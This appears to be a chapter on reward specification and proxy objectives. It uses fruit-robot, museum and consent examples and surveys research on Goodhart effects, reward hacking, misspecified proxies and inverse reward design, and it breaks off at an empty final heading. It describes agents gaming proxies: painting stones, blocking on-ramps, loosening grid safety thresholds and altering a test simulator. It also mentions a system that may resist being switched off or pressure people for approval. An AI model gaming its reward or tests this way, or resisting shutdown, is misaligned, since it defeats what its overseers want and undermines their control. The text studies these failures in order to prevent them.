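Suppose the museum sends its robot to a storeroom that holds both the Picasso and an atom-for-atom copy. However precisely a specification described the canvas's dimensions, pigments and brushstrokes, the copy would also meet it. Such a description works well in practice because real copyists make mistakes, so a close match is good evidence that Picasso painted the canvas. Here the intrinsic description is the proxy, and the target is the extrinsic property of having been painted by Picasso. The robot cannot change who painted the copy, but it can swap the labels or alter the catalogue.

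Even when an object's origin matters, how much it matters is a separate question. In *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes questions the common assumptions that things valued for their history are irreplaceable and must be preserved. A museum might refuse a perfect copy of its Picasso but gladly exchange the original for two other Picassos. An unlimited penalty for losing the painting would misstate what that museum wants.

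Whether a patient has consented to an operation depends on facts outside the consent form. A hospital that uses an AI to schedule operations might want it to schedule only those the patient has agreed to. The easy specification is a form with the right words and marks in the signature box. But two forms can look identical when the patient signed one after a proper explanation and a clerk traced her signature on the other. Requiring that the patient made the marks herself adds an extrinsic condition, but not the right one, since she could have signed under sedation. She can also change her mind on the way to the operating theatre, and the form will still show her signature.

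A description of the patient's brain would not establish consent either. A perfect duplicate of her, created a moment ago, would seem to remember hearing the surgeon explain the risks and then agreeing, although neither had happened to her. Consent is therefore a relation between a patient, a particular operation, and what people told her about it. It also illustrates Baron's point about values that call for restraint. A reward for each consent would give the AI a reason to press patients into agreeing, whereas a hospital mainly wants nobody to operate without consent.

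In the third case, a woman buys a robot to help her father, Tom, up the stairs. If the specification describes a man with a certain face, a certain voice and stiff knees, then a perfect duplicate of Tom meets it too. The robot could help the duplicate instead and do just as much good, but Tom's daughter would not get what she asked for. Being Tom fails the duplicate test, as being Barack Obama did, because a perfect duplicate would be a different person.

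People's attachments are often to individuals in this way. Langton discusses the letters of Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Kant in 1791 that she had found nothing that could replace the man she had lost. But someone can ask the robot to help a particular man without being attached to him. A charity might name Tom only because he is next on its list of people who need help, and be equally satisfied if the robot helped his neighbour. The daughter and the charity could therefore give the robot the same instruction and mean different things by it.

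### A two-step test

These cases suggest a test for any property that a designer is thinking of putting into an objective.

1. Ask whether a perfect duplicate could lack the property. If it could, the property is extrinsic, and whatever would make the duplicate lack it is a circumstance to vary.
2. Imagine that circumstance changed while the thing itself stays the same, and ask whether the principal would still want the thing. If the verdict changes, the relation belongs to the target. If it does not, the relation was only a sign.

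The verdicts below are those that an ordinary customer, museum, hospital and daughter would probably give.

| Property | What stays the same | What changes | Would the principal still want it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector marked the apple | The apple's condition | The inspector was ill and marked nothing | Yes | Sign |
| Picasso painted the canvas | Every atom of the canvas | A copyist painted it last year | No | Part of the target |
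| A signed form for the operation is on file | The patient's informed agreement | A clerk lost the form | Yes | Sign |
| The patient agreed to the operation | The form and the medical benefit | A clerk traced the signature | No | Part of the target |
| The man on the stairs is Tom | The man's needs and the help he gets | He is Tom's duplicate | No | Part of the target |

A hospital's lawyer might answer differently about the lost form, because the lawyer wants evidence for a court as well as consent. The test shows what a particular principal wants, so different principals can get different results for the same property.

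In the second step, a museum director may turn down the copy only because visitors would pay less to see it. Similarly, Langton gives the example of a philistine who values a Picasso as a way of impressing friends. To separate these motives from valuing the painting's origin for itself, the designer should also hold the consequences fixed by stipulating that nobody will ever discover the substitution. The philistine should then be happy with the copy. A director who now accepts it was after the income, while one who still refuses wants the painting's origin for itself.

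A relation can also belong to the target without affecting the verdict in every case. If an operation would kill the patient, the hospital will reject it whether or not she has agreed, and a designer who looked only at that case would wrongly conclude that consent was only a sign of the target. A better test varies consent in a case where the operation would help her. If changing only the relation changes the verdict even once, the relation matters, but it may still matter if the verdict in a single case stays the same.

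The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different thought experiment by G. E. Moore, who asked which things we would judge to be good if they existed by themselves, "in absolute isolation". This removes too much for the museum's purposes, because a canvas alone in the universe has no painter, and the relation between canvas and painter is the one in question. The two-step test changes one relation at a time and leaves the rest of the world in place.

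### Where the test strains

Sometimes the principal has no verdict to give. Suppose that restorers have replaced half the paint on the Picasso over the years, and the robot has to choose between it and a less famous work in perfect condition. The director may not know whether the restored canvas still counts as what the museum wanted. If pressed, the director would say yes or no, but the answer might reflect how somebody phrased the question. The museum's trustees may also disagree. In a related point, Tucker argues against inferring a thing's value from people's attitudes because some people value what others hate. A designer can choose whose verdict counts but should leave the unsettled cases open, for instance by having the robot bring neither canvas until somebody decides.

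Pressure can also change a principal's verdict. Philosophers discuss an evil demon who threatens to make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. You would have good reason to comply, but that would not make the demon valuable. This is the "wrong kind of reason" problem, and a designer faces the same difficulty when a principal praises the copy because of a threat or a bribe. An AI rewarded for approval may have an incentive to exert such pressure itself.

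The distinction between what a thing's value rests on and what confers it suggests a partial remedy. According to *A Distinction in Value*, if people's preferences confer value, their actual preferences may confer it even on things in imagined situations where they would have preferred something else. So the designer should describe to the director, as she is now, a future in which the robot has talked her into liking copies, and ask what she thinks of it. If the designer waited until the robot had persuaded her, she would probably approve. This remedy works only if nobody has manipulated the director's present view.

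Verdicts that rest on factual mistakes are the hardest to use. An essay in Boston Review describes a man who takes pleasure in owning what he believes is a real Rolex. If a thief replaced it with a good fake, his pleasure would continue as long as he didn't notice. His reactions would therefore suggest that the watch's origin does not matter to him. To find out whether it does, the designer has to describe the swap as a hypothetical and ask whether he would mind.

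A description can mislead too if the principal draws the wrong conclusion from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of medical test results that are good only because they indicate good health. A patient who imagines getting bad results will probably imagine being ill, and reject the results for that reason. To find out whether she cares about the results themselves, the designer must add that she is equally healthy whether the results are good or bad, and that the laboratory made an error in one case.

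False beliefs about causes need the same treatment. A customer who thinks the inspector's stamp keeps fruit fresh will refuse an unstamped apple, and the test will wrongly include the stamp in the target. The designer can correct the belief and ask again, but only if he or she knows it is false. If the designer shares the belief, the customer will give the same confident answer every time.

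## How optimisation separates a proxy from its target

Suppose the fruit robot earns 1 point for each red item it delivers, and an hour of picking yields 10 red items, 96% of them edible. The robot has also found a pot of red paint, and an hour of painting stones yields 40 red items, none of them edible. The true reward is 1 for each edible item and −1 for each inedible one.

| One hour of | Red items | Edible items | Proxy score | True score |
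|---|---|---|---|---|
| picking | 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 9.6 − 0.4 = 9.2 |
| painting | 40 | 0 | 40 | −40 |

Each hour the robot spends painting instead of picking raises the proxy score by 30 and lowers the true score by 49.2. If it paints for slightly less than a fifth of its time, the harm cancels all the good it does. A clumsy robot would hardly ever manage to paint a stone and deliver it, so its two scores rise and fall together. The scores diverge when training makes the robot better at earning the proxy reward.

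### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

In the *regressional* effect, the proxy is the target plus some error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick an error that raises the score. Suppose the seller ranks orchards by the edible share of a small sample, and half the variation between samples is due to chance. An orchard whose sample scored 10 points above average is then probably only about 5 points better than average. This happens without any change in circumstances, because the link between proxy and target was imperfect from the start. The top-scoring orchard may still be the best choice.

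In the *extremal* effect, very high scores come from unusual conditions in which the link between proxy and target fails. Redder apples are usually riper, but the very reddest in a large warehouse may be overripe. A robot that searches for the reddest apples finds ones unlike those its designers looked at, even though it has not altered any of them.

Painting is an example of the *causal* effect. Ripening makes fruit both red and edible, while paint only makes things red. By using paint, the agent itself breaks the link between redness and edibility. The effect is also partly extremal, since no picker ever delivered 40 red items in an hour. In the *adversarial* effect, somebody else breaks the link because of the rule, as when a grower learns that the robot takes red fruit and dyes a load of unripe apples.

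Larger samples reduce the regressional effect but do not solve the problem of painting. If the share of red fruit that is edible rose from 96% to 100%, the proxy would look better in any ordinary test, but an hour of painting would still be worth −40.

### Unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies such that one scores strictly higher on the first function and the other scores strictly higher on the second. Picking and painting are two such policies. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*, and a higher score on the proxy never means a worse result on the target.

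Small differences in value can decide whether a proxy is hackable. Suppose the household robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone (2 points to 1), but the owner prefers the kitchen (3 to 2.5).

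Harmless proxies of this kind no longer exist once the robot can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, as a constant reward does, or if both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.

The result depends on a policy's return being linear in its *visit counts*, which reflect how often and how soon the policy takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by the visit count for its state and action. A policy whose counts are halfway between those of two others therefore has a return halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function.

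Suppose that two non-trivial rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Some policy must then be best under both rewards, because otherwise a best policy under one and a best policy under the other would be ranked in opposite orders. Similarly, some policy must be worst under both. Suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin once at the start, then follows the best policy if it lands heads and the worst if it lands tails. As the probability of heads increases from 0 to 1, the expected return under each reward rises linearly from its lowest value to its highest.

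If another policy scored the same as the 70% mixture on the proxy but the same as the 40% mixture on the true reward, the 55% mixture would score below that policy on the proxy and above it on the true reward, which is a reversal. To rule out reversals, the two percentages must be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies alike.

A robot that chooses afresh at every step, with no memory, cannot toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. For such robots, the proof uses geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward has a direction in which returns rise fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The set of all policies has room for small steps in every direction. The same is true of the set of policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy,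 and of the set that are nearly deterministic.

When an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, the proxy and the true reward may never rank two of them in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward, and any finite list in which at least two policies differ in their visit counts, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. For instance, the red rule is harmless if the fruit robot can only pick or rest.

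The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition also counts harmless pairs. For example, some policy for a dishwashing robot might solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but nobody expects the robot to find it. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

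### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too demanding to describe the proxies that designers use, because a designer usually picks a reward that works for some typical behaviour they have in mind. They therefore start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and count a reward as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

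Under this definition, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward depends on circumstances. Suppose a fruit robot picks for 80% of its hours, rests for the other 20% and never paints. If we score each hour by its average yield, picking earns 10 on the proxy and 9.2 on the true reward, and resting earns 0 on both, so the correlation is 1. If the robot paints for one hour in a thousand instead of resting, the correlation falls to about 0.80. A designer who had measured only the first robot would have had no warning of this, because that robot never painted.

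In a more realistic case, the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues trained autonomous cars to raise average speed, and the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, but commutes became arbitrarily long for drivers stuck on the ramps. Higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, where human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, but the correlation did not hold when the cars blocked the ramps.

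### Rewards that leave something out

How far the true score can fall depends on what the proxy omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes and assume a person wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

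If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends at its lowest value. If any of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy does mention and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can go below 0 and that the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. At first the system is below the limit, so both can rise to about 3.7 without lowering the others, which brings the total to 19.5. After that, every further gain in the proxy requires lowering diversity or well-being.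 The system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1.

A loss of this size is bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to show that optimisation can make things arbitrarily bad. The first is *compactness*, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than any given level. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical assumptions, guarantee this. The second is that the lowest possible value of some attribute the proxy omits is low enough. When both conditions hold, the result does not depend on how the robot searches.

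### Objections to the true and proxy utility model

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth keeps this model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

To see the weakness, suppose that only happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ matter, that the true utility is $x+y$, and that the proxy is $x$ alone. The possible states are those where $2^x+2^y\le 20$ and neither quantity is negative. Maximising the proxy leads to $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$, for a true utility of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second, beauty can fall by only 2 before it reaches its minimum, and the rise in happiness outweighs that loss.

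The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If we squash $x+y$ into a scale from 0 to 1, the ranking of states stays the same and optimising the proxy leads to the same lopsided corner, but compactness fails.

Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than they were. The recommender satisfies the condition, since the best possible total without well-being is about 17.3, below the starting total of 18. Actual Balance also assumes less about the true utility function, because it uses only the ranking of states.

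The original theorem does have a stronger conclusion. Actual Balance implies that the outcome is worse than the starting point, whereas compactness and low minimums together imply that it can be arbitrarily bad, which is impossible if utility has a lower bound. Actual Balance is also not necessary for harm. If the recommender had started at 2, 2, 6 and 6, its total of 16 would have been below 17.3, so the condition would have failed, but the total would still have dropped to 14.1.

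Neth also lists limits of the model as a whole, including that it leaves out uncertainty and other agents. Its proxies mention some of the things people value, so the red rule does not fit the model as described, because the customers do not want redness at all. The argument that unmentioned features are driven to their minimum can still be extended to this case, since it requires only that the proxy rise with the features it mentions. Redness can be treated as a feature that adds to the proxy but not to the true utility.

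The theorems concern the long run and do not show when the damage begins, a limit that is harder to overcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least, while the robot holds the others fixed. In their model, this leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that somebody who could measure every attribute would not need a proxy. A more modest plan is to stop optimising when outcomes get worse, but this assumes that the designer notices in time and that the system does not resist being switched off.

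### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to convey to rule out disaster. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns how its environment works. Once it has learned this, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

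They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained network for a policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superb planner that pursues an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit that reward and probably destroys what people value. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^{\dagger}$ somewhere between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

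$$I(R^{*};\hat R)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\!\left(V^{\dagger}\,\big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy $\hat R$ carries about the true reward $R^{*}$. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward that a planner with an unrelated goal would earn. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are flips of two weighted coins with the given chances of heads. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in.

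The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each good outcome is reachable in one environment out of a million, the designer has to describe about a million good outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

The inputs determine whether the bound is alarming. With a threshold of 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ equal to 0.01 and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind for an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid, where one outcome is a whole future record of requests, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them. All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured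 the quantities.

In the same example, the company rewards the agent for having few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that it keeps passing the tests. These changes could cause a disastrous blackout. The company could forbid these tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every possible trick in advance.

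The result relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a similar one. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into cells that share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information may still be huge, but this holds only if the cells are hard to reach. If one cell contained every way of keeping the grid running properly, an agent could reach it in almost any environment, and $1/p$ would be close to 1. The second assumption is that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful, because people's wants developed in the world they live in.

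The paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, will beat the best policy chosen without that information, provided that the best such policies sometimes differ in how well they do. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists but gives no method for finding it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give up the comparison with a planner that has an unrelated goal, because it depends on facts about what such a planner would achieve. They use two other reference points. The *baseline value* $V^{\varnothing}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants and follows the simplest possible probability distribution,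 the one that the shortest program can describe. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

for a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In a small grid world that the paper works out, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that brings the value down to 7.0 has undone a tenth of the difference, and one that brings it down to 3.9 has undone half.

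In the computer game Minecraft, for example, a player might spend months building a city. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy it, and so would filling it with air. A very short program can describe either result but not the city. A malicious agent could do worse by building something the player detests, such as a city of giant spiders.

Marklund and colleagues point out that a hackable pair may still lead to a beneficial policy, and that comparing a result with a single base policy does not distinguish a slightly worse result from a ruinous one. Their scale addresses these limits of the earlier definitions. However, their definition does not predict when catastrophes will happen. It also assumes that the baseline is better than the orthogonal value, which would be false for someone whose present circumstances were bad enough.

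### Staying close to the base policy

If a proxy works for the behaviour its designer had in mind, one remedy is to keep the agent near that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy $\pi$ improves on the base policy $\pi_b$:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R^{*})-J(\pi_b,R^{*})}{\sigma_{R^{*}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_b,\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^{2})\,\chi^{2}}\right)$$

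$J$ is the return, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of the new visit frequency to the old one, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The bound suggests training the agent on its proxy return minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the penalty is heavier when the correlation $r$ is weaker.

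Under the base policy, the fruit robot paints for one hour in a thousand and earns 8.0 on the proxy and 7.3 on the true reward. The penalty uses a $\lambda$ of about 2.4. Painting full-time would be 1,000 times as frequent as under the base policy, so $\chi^2$ is 999 and the penalised score is 40 − 77 = −37. Picking full-time has a $\chi^2$ of only 0.25 and a penalised score of 8.8. The penalised score is highest when the robot picks for about 99.2% of the time and paints for the rest. It then paints eight times as much as under the base policy, but its true reward still rises from 7.3 to 8.8 because it no longer rests.

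Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with the usual one in chatbot training, which limits how far the agent's choice of action in each state departs from the base policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They used five environments:

- the traffic simulator, with average speed as the proxy;
- a simulated pandemic, in which the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions;
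- a simulator of diabetes patients, in which the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health;
- a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward;
- a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered.

The table gives the true reward, with higher numbers better. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

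| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

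The diabetes results show why the states a policy visits matter as well as its actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in each decision, but over many decisions it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states increases when glucose reaches these unusual levels. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. Chi-squared divergence penalises very unusual text much more heavily.

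The penalised figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the experimenters could identify because they could measure the true reward. A designer usually cannot measure it, although the chi-squared penalty on visits also worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. Staying close to familiar behaviour also limits how much an agent can improve, because it misses good policies that nobody has tried. In the pandemic experiment, the penalised policy improved on the base policy by about 1 point, while a policy trained on the true reward improved by almost 10.

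### Inverse reward design

A designer can also keep the proxy and change how the robot reads it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with a particular environment $M$ in mind and presumably checked that it led to good behaviour there. The robot therefore assigns each possible true reward $R$ a probability according to

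$$P(R\mid \hat R,M)\;\propto\;P(R)\,P(\hat R\mid R,M)$$

where $P(R)$ is how plausible $R$ was to begin with. The last factor is the chance that somebody who wanted $R$ would have written $\hat R$, and it is higher the better $\hat R$ performs in $M$ by the standard of $R$.

Suppose the fruit seller wrote "1 point for each red item" for an orchard with no paint. Picking red fruit was about the best thing to do there whether the seller wanted red things or edible ones, so the written reward is little evidence of which the seller wanted. In a shed with paint, the best action depends on the answer. A robot that is 90% confident the seller wanted red things and maximises expected reward still paints, because painting has an expected reward of 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 40 = 32 and picking has one of about 9.9. The method therefore has the robot plan cautiously, choosing the action with the best worst case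 across the rewards it considers plausible. The worst case is −40 for painting and 9.2 for picking, so the robot picks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target across grass and dirt, without thinking of lava, and the robot then has to cross maps that contain lava. A robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to avoid the lava. The cautious robot infers that the reward would have looked just as good to the designer whether lava was harmless or deadly, so it tends to go round. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only raw sensor readings that differed from those of familiar terrain, and it still learned to avoid the lava.

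Unlike the penalty on visits, this method allows new behaviour as long as every plausible reward function scores it well. But it discourages good surprises as well as dangerous ones, so a fruit robot might leave a new variety of yellow cherry on the tree. The robot's hypotheses must also include the right one. If the robot can represent colour and weight but nothing that corresponds to edibility, all its hypotheses may assign a high reward to the painted stones.

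## Rewarding states for what they lead to

A fruit seller wants crates in the dispatch bay because a van normally takes them from there to customers. If a robot earns a point for each day that a crate stands in the bay, it scores highest by keeping the van away, so the fruit doesn't reach customers. The robot may also earn points by carrying rotten fruit to the bay, but the rule would be faulty even if all the fruit were good.

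Rules like this reward a state for what usually follows it. Designers often write them on purpose, because a robot that gets no reward until a customer has an apple in hand can take a very long time to learn anything. Reward models can also learn such rules from human judgements without anybody intending it.

### Reward and value

The *value* of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards. Suppose a crate of ten edible apples stands in the bay, and each apple earns 1 point on delivery. The van comes on nine mornings out of ten, and fruit that misses it spoils. Without discounting, the state's value is 9. The value is 0 if a flood closes the road, or if the robot carries every crate back to the store before the van arrives. The reward for having the crate in the bay is 0 in all three cases.

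A state's value is therefore extrinsic. It depends on the environment's *dynamics*, which are the probabilities that one state follows another, and on what the agent does next. Two identical bays could differ in value because only one has an open road outside. The reward for a state need not depend on the dynamics or on the agent's next actions. It may depend on other outside facts, as the museum's reward for a Picasso depends on who painted it, but those facts are not about the future.

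An observer can easily confuse what a person values for its own sake with what she values for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and chose them for her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

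To define the mistake exactly, they judge a policy by its average reward per step in the long run, and write $r_*$ for the best average that any policy achieves. Since total reward over an endless future can be infinite, they count only what each step adds above that average:

$$V_*(s)=\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\Big((\bar r_0-r_*)+\gamma\,(\bar r_1-r_*)+\gamma^{2}\,(\bar r_2-r_*)+\cdots\Big)$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average reward at step $t$ for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows the optimal policy, and $\gamma$ approaches 1 from below. $V_*(s)$ measures how much an optimal agent gains or loses by starting in state $s$. A proxy $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if

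$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

for some $c>0$, some number $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. If $\beta$ is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and if $\beta$ is 1, the proxy rewards each state by its value. The constants $c$ and $k$ allow for a different unit and a different zero point, neither of which affects how policies rank.

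### A loaded van at the gate

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states, which could describe an orchard. In the *common state*, a robot waits for a crop and earns 0. In the *instrumental goal*, a loaded van stands at the gate and costs 1 a day to hire. In the *terminal goal*, the fruit reaches customers, which is worth $M$. The robot can choose "move" or "stay". Moving from the common state succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ each day, moving from the gate always leads to a delivery, and after a delivery the robot always returns to waiting.

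Let $M$ be 20 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. A robot that always moves averages 102 days per cycle: 100 days of waiting, one with the van at the gate and one of delivery. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or about 0.19 a day, and no policy does better. A robot that loads the van and leaves it at the gate earns −1 a day, which is the worst possible average.

Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each day with a loaded van, and otherwise gives the true reward. A cycle earns 21 in 102 days, or about 0.21 a day. Leaving the loaded van at the gate earns 1 a day, so the robot never delivers anything.

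| Policy | True reward per day | Proxy reward per day | Reward per day if $V_*$ is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, then wait for the next crop | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Keep the loaded van at the gate | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |

The last column sets the value of waiting to 0, which makes the loaded van worth 18.6 and the delivery 19.8. The two values are close because, once the van is loaded, the long wait is over and the delivery is only a day away.

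The designer's proxy has a degree of conflation of only about 0.10, and 0.06 would have been enough to keep the van at the gate. Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation $\beta>0$, however small, if $M is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the optimal policy for every proxy with at least that degree of conflation earns −1 a day. The proof in an extended version of the paper (2025) shows that $\varepsilon<\beta/3$ and $M>9/\beta^2$ suffice. With $\beta=0.1$, the second condition requires $M$ to be above 900, so the failure at $M=20$ shows that the bounds are far from tight.

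The result depends on the long wait. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, a cycle would take four days and earn 5.25 a day on the same proxy, so the robot would deliver. It would then keep the van at the gate only if the degree of conflation exceeded about 0.63. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to conflation when the agent cannot often return to high-reward states and can easily remain in a state with high value but low reward.

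The value of a loaded van depends on somebody delivering the fruit. Here that takes further action by the robot, and rewarding the robot for the loaded van removes its reason to take that action.

### How preference learning turns value into reward

Reward models are open to the same mistake. When people compare pairs of short clips, as the labellers did for the backflip, the learning algorithm commonly assumes that they judge each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in it. The probability of choosing clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is then

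$$P(h\text{ over }h')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{h} r-\sum_{h'} r\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

But people also care about how a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who only wants a certain chess player to win, but who may prefer a clip in which that player captures the queen. In the paper's model, a person judges a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of the rewards before the final state plus the value the person assigns to that state.

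In Theorem 2 of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, people choose by bootstrapped return, but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. Suppose each comparison shows two one-step clips that start in the same state. The starting state's reward cancels out, so the person's choices depend only on the difference in value between the two end states. The algorithm attributes this difference to the end states' rewards. With unlimited data, and comparisons that connect all the states in a chain, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant.

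In the orchard, two kinds of comparison are enough to connect the states. One starts from waiting and compares more waiting with a loaded van. The other starts from the loaded van and compares the van still at the gate with a delivery. The values of the loaded van and the delivery differ by 1.19, so the person chooses the delivery about 77% of the time. A person who judged the end states by reward alone would choose it practically every time, because the rewards differ by 21. From the 77%, the algorithm infers that a delivery is only slightly better than a loaded van.

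According to Theorem 3, the optimal policy under this learned reward earns −1 a day whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this threshold is about 1.01. A delivery must be worth more than 1 to cover the van hire, so the robot in this orchard will fail to make almost any delivery worth making.

An algorithm could not learn the exact values from any real data set. The model predicts that a person prefers more waiting to a loaded van about once in 120 million comparisons, and the data would have to include such choices for the algorithm to learn that the two rewards differ by 18.6. But a rough estimate does just as much harm. If the learned reward scores a delivery 1.19 higher than the loaded van, the robot stays at the gate if the loaded van scores at least 0.012 more than waiting.

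Longer clips contain more of the true rewards, so the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment here too, although Theorem 3 covers only one-step comparisons.

### How far the example generalises

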